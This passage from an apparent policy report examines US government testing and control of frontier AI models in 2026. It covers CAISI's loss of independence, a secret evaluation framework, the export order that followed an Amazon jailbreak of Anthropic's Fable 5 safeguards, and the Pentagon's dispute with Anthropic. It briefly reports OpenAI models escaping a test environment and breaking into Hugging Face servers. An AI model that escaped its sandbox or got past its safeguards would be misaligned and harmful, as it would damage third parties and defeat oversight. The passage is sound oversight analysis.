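An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, but Trump withdrew it in May, saying it could hold back American innovation. The Brennan Center, citing media reports, says David Sacks was instrumental in the withdrawal. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, and reportedly dropped his objections once the period was cut to 30 days. The law firm Jenner & Block confirms the cut in *New AI Executive Order* but does not say who asked for it.

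If the reports are right, a former official with access to the president changed the terms with little bargaining among the agencies, which then had to work with the result. Krasner's argument that leaders decide, and choose whom to listen to, fits this episode better than Allison's Model III does.

The order also doesn't say what happens if testers haven't finished after 30 days or disagree with the developer about a flaw. Because the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway, though few would risk it. Ten days after the signing, Commerce's export control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models. The department had lost influence over testing, but export controls gave it a much stronger tool. Developers can also benefit from cooperating. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*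 advised companies that early engagement could help them influence the choice of trusted partners and build credibility with the security agencies.

### The contest for control

The struggle over CAISI began before the order and continued after it. Officials have confirmed some of the events but said little about the reasons for them.

| Event in 2026 | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
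| New director, April | Commerce announced that it had chosen Chris Fall, after first selecting Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher | Burns was out because the White House learned of his time at Anthropic |
| End of public reports, June | Publication stopped, and members of Congress asked why | Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials ordered it |
| Rivalry over AI security, June | The White House said that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were working closely together | Each thought the other was handling it badly |
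| Fall's resignation, July | Commerce confirmed that he was leaving after three months | No reason reported |
| New reporting line, autumn | The White House did not answer questions about it | CAISI officials received a request to report informally to a White House office |

Commerce told Mitchell that it had changed its mind while Burns was still being onboarded. According to MeriTalk's summary, The Washington Post reported instead that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. His past was politically awkward because Anthropic was then in a bitter contract dispute with the Pentagon. It was also an ordinary conflict of interest, since CAISI's director oversees tests of Anthropic's models and its rivals'. Either concern could have led to his removal, and the public record doesn't show which one did.

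Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had no such ties, but he stayed only until July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head.

### The halt to public reports

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story, the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

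Security is a good reason to withhold a report that explains how a model breaks into computers, but a weaker reason to stop reports like the one on DeepSeek, since an attacker can download that model and try it. The pause was also supposed to last only while agencies implemented the order, and they finished the main part, the testing framework, by August. CAISI had still not resumed publication in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

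CAISI's published assessments of named models had been of Chinese systems, most recently DeepSeek's V4 Pro on May 1. Stopping them deprived the administration of reports that made American companies look good, so the theory that the White House silenced CAISI to protect American developers has a problem too. A simpler possibility is that officials setting up a new testing process did not want another part of the government announcing its own results. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

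Having two testers can be worthwhile because they may miss different things, and Senator Budd wanted to keep both. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, he praised the NSA's expertise and asked them to let the two bodies work together. He also asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help outside researchers and American developers improve their own tests.

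Budd belongs to the president's party, and so does Jay Obernolte, a California congressman who wants to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST by law. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's story. A developer can want a stronger tester for selfish reasons, since a clean result from a public tester is worth more to its customers than one from a secret process, and OpenAI had been working with CAISI since 2024. OpenAI may also have thought that CAISI did good work.

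### Cabinet rivalries

In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the contest at cabinet level, relying mostly on anonymous sources. Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved in AI security, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Both Cairncross and Fall were holding technical meetings in Washington. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favor, partly because he lacked a firm grasp of his department's jurisdiction, until the export order against Anthropic restored his standing. One senior official said Lutnick was "fixing a problem" and "not being a problem."

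Whitford (2026), writing in July for the regulatory news service MLex, also noted an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. Halperin would have expected something close to this, since each office was defending its role. But the reported arguments were about who should lead and how fast the government should move. Nobody in these accounts disputes a test result or describes a finding that changed under pressure. There is therefore fairly good evidence that interests affected who tests AI models and what the public hears, but no direct evidence that they altered the results.

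Testing went on although the agencies had not finished the rules for it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google said on July 21 it had let the government see a cybersecurity model early.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework was complete, but would not describe it. The framework was unclassified, but the official said this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day officials went through the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that it was "baffling" to regulate such an important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary.

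One of its terms did become public. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that the framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, although officials told the companies that they were considering including them. A review before release would matter most for these models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal basis, but not for the secret benchmark or the threshold. The first response, in September, was 132 pages long. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly all of it, leaving little new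 information beyond the names of two people who had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a shorter list of documents. On October 30 the government refused to release any of them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It still had to describe the withheld documents in an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes.

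| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security; a cybersecurity information law; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security; the same information law; commercial confidentiality |

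The earliest message on the list about trusted partners is five weeks older than the framework, so officials were clearing organizations for early access before the rules were finished. The only document that the government cites on its legal authority is a draft of the order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but the official in August had called the framework unclassified. Perhaps the official was wrong, part of the text is classified, or somebody classified it later. By early November no court appeared to have ruled on the refusal.

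The government said it had drawn the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that the developers supplied. Companies usually have a right to keep such lists private. But this arrangement means that a developer's customers could get a powerful security tool before their competitors, who can't find out who has it or how to qualify.

### Ten million dollars

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. It is supposed to test models from at least five American developers, assess foreign ones, help develop standards and represent the United States abroad. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overhead, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

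An office of this size may do shallow or late work even without pressure from above. A lack of money would also make CAISI rely more on a developer's own tests, which would make it harder to check the developer's claims. But a lack of money can't explain why the reports stopped, because posting a report costs almost nothing once the expensive testing is done.

In the autumn, two former officials told the Associated Press about the request to report informally to a White House office. They did not want to be named because they feared repercussions for people still at CAISI. The story does not name the office or say whether anyone there has asked for changes to a finding. The White House replied with a general statement about its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers, which Sacks had joined earlier in the year.

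Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The public descriptions give the force no role in testing models.

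Clayton's two roles could still affect the tests. DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) that Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Congress created that intelligence post after the Iraq estimate, partly to keep it apart from the agencies' arguments. Clayton doesn't run the NSA, but he now has a policy to defend, and the NSA's judgments about AI models could help or hurt that policy.

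### Arguments over secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar. For some parts, this is plainly right. A description of how a model found a flaw in a power company's software would help an attacker until the company fixed the flaw. A developer that knew the benchmark tasks could train its model to do badly on them. Secret testing also lets the NSA use what it knows about foreign intelligence services, which CAISI could never put in a public report. The NSA does sometimes warn the public, as it did in the encryption case.

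These arguments apply to the test's contents and results, but they are much less convincing for the procedure, which is what Protect Democracy asked for. An attacker gains little from learning how long a review lasts, who can appeal or which law authorizes it. The government says it can't separate any harmless passage from the rest, even in a seven-page document that it has already shown to the companies under review. That is hard to believe of all seven pages, though it may be true of a few paragraphs.

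Secret participation also creates the problem that Dye described, because outsiders cannot distinguish a developer with a bad result from one that never took part. The government could avoid most of this problem by publishing a list of the models it has reviewed.

Protect Democracy's complaint also compares the government with private testers. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent organizations that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Outsiders learned in about six weeks how the safeguards had failed, but they still can't tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI was explaining an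 incident that was already public, while the government often deals with models the public hasn't seen. Still, it shows that publishing detailed information about dangerous behavior is possible.

### Arguments over closeness to the White House

Some people see advantages for CAISI in working closely with the president's staff, which could bring it the prominence and perhaps the money it needs. The nuclear laboratories' experience supports this view. Sandia's warnings stalled for years at lower levels, but officials acted on the worst case within a year of the two responsible secretaries hearing about it. A CAISI official with direct access to the White House could get a warning to someone with authority in an afternoon.

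The critics interviewed by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. CAISI is in a weak position to resist because it has a tiny budget and no permanent director. Of the last two people chosen for the job, the first was gone within days and the second within months. Helms had far more power at the CIA in 1967, and he still gave up his analysts' count of enemy forces, partly to protect his access to the president.

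How much closeness to the White House helps or harms CAISI probably depends on whether CAISI can also report its findings to anyone else. Sandia's warning finally got through because a visiting senator heard it. When CAISI could publish, a White House official who wanted to suppress a finding risked readers noticing that a report was missing. Now its results go only to other officials. Because the new reporting line is informal, a request to soften a result might leave no document for Congress or a court to ask for.

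## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took both models off the market for everyone. It was the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model, and it came during a disagreement about how serious a single jailbreak was. The evidence came from Amazon, Anthropic and government testers, who all had something to gain or lose.

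### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to selected organizations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

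Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. Fortune (2026) also relayed a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it is unclear who started the conversation.

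At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. An administration official said officials had already talked with Anthropic for hours that day and failed to get it to withdraw the model.

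The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models worldwide. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing what the order meant in practice, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

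### The return of the models

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the first talks ended two days later without an agreement. On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed blocked for four more days, although it had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This sequence makes sense if officials cared mostly about who could access the underlying model, because they knew who the Mythos users were.

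Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks the ones that look harmful. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Blocking 99% of attempts is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 99.9%, the figure given in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the chance would be about 10%. Anthropic responds that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker.

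Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier doesn't change the model's abilities or address techniques that nobody has found yet. If officials feared that Fable's safeguards might fail in general, a filter for one known technique did little to address that concern. In the negotiations, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, computing power for government tests, staff to work beside the testers, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. These are sensible safety measures, and they also give the agencies more influence over Anthropic's next release.

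### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic tested whether the jailbreak let users do anything they could not do with other tools. It found that three less capable models (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. By this measure, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

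Officials were more concerned with what the safeguards were holding back than with the harmless material that first got through. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious.

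Anthropic has a good technical reply. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets a little way into the margin is still far from the abilities that Anthropic most wants to block. But Anthropic also says that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, so the officials' worry was reasonable. The same worry applies to every developer with a comparable model, though the order named only Anthropic.

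The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who helped create the Pentagon's first program to pay people for reporting software flaws. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behavior was ordinary defensive work, which Anthropic could not block without making the model less useful to defenders. The later increase in blocked coding requests partly supports her argument.

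Moussouris was not a neutral choice, since Anthropic picked her and gave her the report, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for security work. But she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, which gave her some reason to be careful about criticizing the department. Officials could have brought in a second expert to respond to her. Instead, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat".

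Other security professionals signed an open letter against the order. According to Moussouris, they had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued the models but much weaker evidence about the jailbreak.

### The complaint about Anthropic's attitude

Some officials objected less to the jailbreak than to how Anthropic responded to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios there was a "lack of seriousness" at the company, and that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix it, but a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

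The two sides also disagree about the launch. Officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order on early access, which Trump had signed a week before the release. But the order was voluntary, and its testing framework was still unfinished. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, while a source close to the company told Axios only that officials had known about it and had not objected. The difference matters because an agency that approved a model has more of its reputation at stake if the model fails than one that simply did not object.

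A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". If the complaint about attitude is sincere, the order was partly a response to the company's conduct, and no test of the model could have resolved that complaint.

### What outsiders can check

The government has not published a rationale for the order. In his letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, carried by News Times (2026). The law he cited concerns exports that foreign military intelligence services might use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, and that he applied a rule written for a few countries, including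 Russia and China, to nearly all foreigners.

In a June 18 letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). By then officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

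A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the problem needed attention. It is unclear how much of this testing came before the order. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday, so testers had about a day to examine Amazon's finding, though they already knew the model from pre-launch tests.

Anthropic has therefore supplied the fullest technical account, and it had the most to lose. Others could in principle verify its comparison, because anyone can get access to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. But they would need Amazon's unpublished report to repeat the test properly.

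CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is also known only secondhand. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and had asked for more. Both accounts may be true, since testers can think safeguards are strong and still want a gap closed. But if CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, its opinion undermines the order its own department issued and would have been awkward to publish even without the pause on reports.

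### Who stood to gain

The table separates each party's known stake from the motives that commentators have suggested. Having a stake does not prove that it affected anyone's judgment.

| Party | Known or reported stake | Conjecture about motive |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Investor in Anthropic; sells access to AI models through its cloud; advises governments on security | That it wanted to hurt Anthropic or protect its own cloud business |
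| Anthropic | New flagship product; planned stock market listing | That it played down the finding to protect sales and the listing |
| The administration | Earlier conflicts with Anthropic; its own program to promote American AI exports | That it used the jailbreak to punish the company |
| NSA | Reportedly wanted export controls before Fable's release | That it wanted to keep the strongest models for the government |
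| Rival developers | Fable's absence removed a competitor | That some of them were among the companies that called officials |

Amazon's investment in Anthropic is a reason to believe that its warning was sincere. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion, and its accounts for the quarter that ended on June 30 record a gain of about $50.5 billion on the stake, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. According to the models of biased advice, a warning should be taken seriously when it comes from someone who would profit from reassurance. But Amazon also had reasons to speak up. Its cloud customers could be victims of an attack, and a company that sells to the government may not want officials to learn later that it kept quiet. There is no public evidence that Jassy expected or wanted a shutdown.

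The calls from the other companies are harder to weigh because nobody has publicly named the callers. A bank worried about its own systems and a developer with a competing model might describe their concerns in the same words. Six callers may also have been passing on the same finding. Anthropic understood that the government had been told of only one potential jailbreak. If so, the extra calls conveyed alarm but added no evidence.

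The order came at a bad time for Anthropic. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed for its listing at the start of June. Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order might make investors doubt whether the company could stay at the frontier. Anthropic's reputation for caution also worked against it. It had promoted Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and one security researcher quoted by Kahn thought the government had taken the company at its word. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic's listing document, published in October, warned investors that its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies routinely list a wide range of risks in such documents, but by calling the action "disproportionate", Anthropic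 was also repeating its side of the argument.

The administration's hostility to Anthropic is well documented. Sacks had publicly accused the company of fear-mongering, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk in March after a contract dispute. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the order, as did a White House official who spoke to Axios. The order also worked against the government's own program for selling American AI abroad, and officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic could have done so with less harm to their own goals. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to withdraw the models so abruptly showed that its decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the program.

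A separate dispute over access to Mythos probably explains more. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would receive the model. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off the telecommunications company when the government asked.

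If these reports are right, some officials wanted the remedy before they heard of Amazon's finding. This looks like the failure mode in which a party uses an assessment in another dispute, although that dispute was also about national security. It would explain why evidence that the jailbreak was minor did not persuade them.

According to Axios, Lutnick acted at Trump's direction. Kessler testified that an order of this kind did not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license application normally gets. Jassy's warning produced a decision in about a day because it went directly to top officials, whereas Sandia's engineers waited sixteen years for a decision on their warning about old bombs. But Jassy's warning also bypassed most of the people who might have asked how much the jailbreak added.

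### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is a rough test of whether hostility to Anthropic explains the order. OpenAI had better relations with the White House, and no one had publicly reported a comparable jailbreak of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had shown the model to the government for about a month before the planned launch. Officials still asked it to hold the model back. Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that the government wanted to test new models before their wider release.

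| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Order, with civil and criminal penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before general release |
| Reported trigger | Amazon's jailbreak report | Concern about the model's capabilities |
| Access during the restriction | None until June 26, then selected US organizations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 partners |
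| Length | 18 days | 13 days, from June 26 to July 9 |

The similar delays are evidence that hostility was not the whole explanation. They are consistent with the official's statement that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. But by late June the government had been criticized for singling out one company, so it also had a reason to treat the next company similarly.

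The difference in form meant that OpenAI delayed a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product from people who were already using it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, but it described its own participation as voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted. Two weeks before agreeing, it had seen a competitor lose its best product in an afternoon. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

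The government published no test results to justify either the export order against Fable or the limit on GPT-5.6. Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether the two models posed similar risks, so they can't judge whether the government treated the two companies fairly.

### What a threshold agreed beforehand would have changed

Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. With an agreed threshold, the parties would have had to choose between their two measures before they knew which company would suffer.

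If the rule had been to act only when a jailbreak gives users something that other public models do not, Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale while Anthropic worked on a fix. Anthropic already had evidence on June 12 that this jailbreak did not meet that standard, and CAISI could have repeated the comparison on the same models within days. If the rule had been to act on any jailbreak of a model as capable as Mythos, the government would have had grounds for the order, but it would have had to apply the rule to OpenAI and Google too. Anthropic argued that such a standard would in effect stop every frontier developer from releasing new models, and officials might have reconsidered it once they saw how much it covered.

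A useful threshold would also include a deadline for repairs and a test that the repair must pass. Anthropic had 90 minutes in June, and nobody has published what its new classifier had to achieve. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown suggested one way to set out such terms, noting that once the department knows which technical features worry it, the department could publish them as a formal export category that applies to every developer.

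A threshold would not have settled who does the scoring. The government had little reason to accept Anthropic's own figures, and a $10 million testing center might struggle to produce its own over a weekend. Developers would also dispute the score, since "more than other public models can do" depends on which models testers choose and how hard they test them. A scale for jailbreaks would not have resolved the dispute over who had access to Mythos either. If that dispute was the main reason for the order, Anthropic could have met the technical standard and still lost its models for a while, though Lutnick would have had to give a different reason.

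## The Pentagon as buyer and judge of AI systems

The officials who restricted Fable 5 were acting as regulators, whereas the Pentagon both buys AI models and decides how risky they are. It therefore has reason to test them carefully, but also to play down anything that would delay or limit a system it wants.

### The contract dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Government users had a looser usage policy than the public and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, among other things. Two prohibitions remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that fire without human involvement.

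In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods, to get Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that Anthropic was too important to lose, even though the first implied that it was too dangerous to buy from.

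Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to impose that ban.

Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater", though he had an obvious motive to belittle a rival that had just taken his customer. The deal showed how little one developer's refusal can achieve when another is ready to sell.

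### Who should limit lawful military use

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the government. He argued that a company can't sell AI to the military and then stop the military from doing its job (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). His argument reflects a reasonable view of authority, in which Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and voters can remove the politicians in charge but not a company's executives.

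There is also the practical argument that a commander can't plan around a tool that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a critical supplier that keeps this kind of control creates uncertainty the military should not have to accept.

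Anthropic replied that it did not want to make military decisions. It said current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also said a promise to stay within the law was not enough, because AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what military users asked Claude to do.

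The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. One was whether a supplier should have a veto, which is a matter of authority. The other was whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, which tests could help to answer. The Pentagon could have taken Anthropic's doubts about reliability seriously and still insisted on making the final decision itself. Instead, the argument over authority took the place of a public assessment of the technology.

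Under the biased-advice models, Anthropic's warning deserves some weight, because a seller turns down revenue when it says its product is unfit for a use. The company later estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But caution is also part of Anthropic's brand, and Axios noted that the company's app went to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the standoff.

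### What the "supply chain risk" label is for

Congress created the first version of the label because it worried that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code or faulty parts in military computer systems. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedures for banning a contractor. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never applied the label to an American company before.

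Hegseth used two laws, which define the risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product, for example so that it stops working |
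| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: label set aside | September 25, 2026: label upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in late 2026 | Blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of an adversary, reasoning that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond.

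The majority in Washington thought motive was irrelevant under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic shaped Claude's behavior "with noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends on what the company does, not why. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception, not honest restrictions in a contract. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the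 threats it had in mind.

The rulings are legally compatible, and the Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Washington court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed several rulings that favored the executive branch. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), so both results may be temporary.

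### A risk assessment or a bargaining tool?

The order of events suggests that the Pentagon used the label as a bargaining tool. Hegseth threatened to apply it on a Tuesday and announced it that Friday. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated the following Monday. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write such an assessment, but Michael wrote this one himself, while he was still negotiating the contract. On March 4, two days after his memo called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

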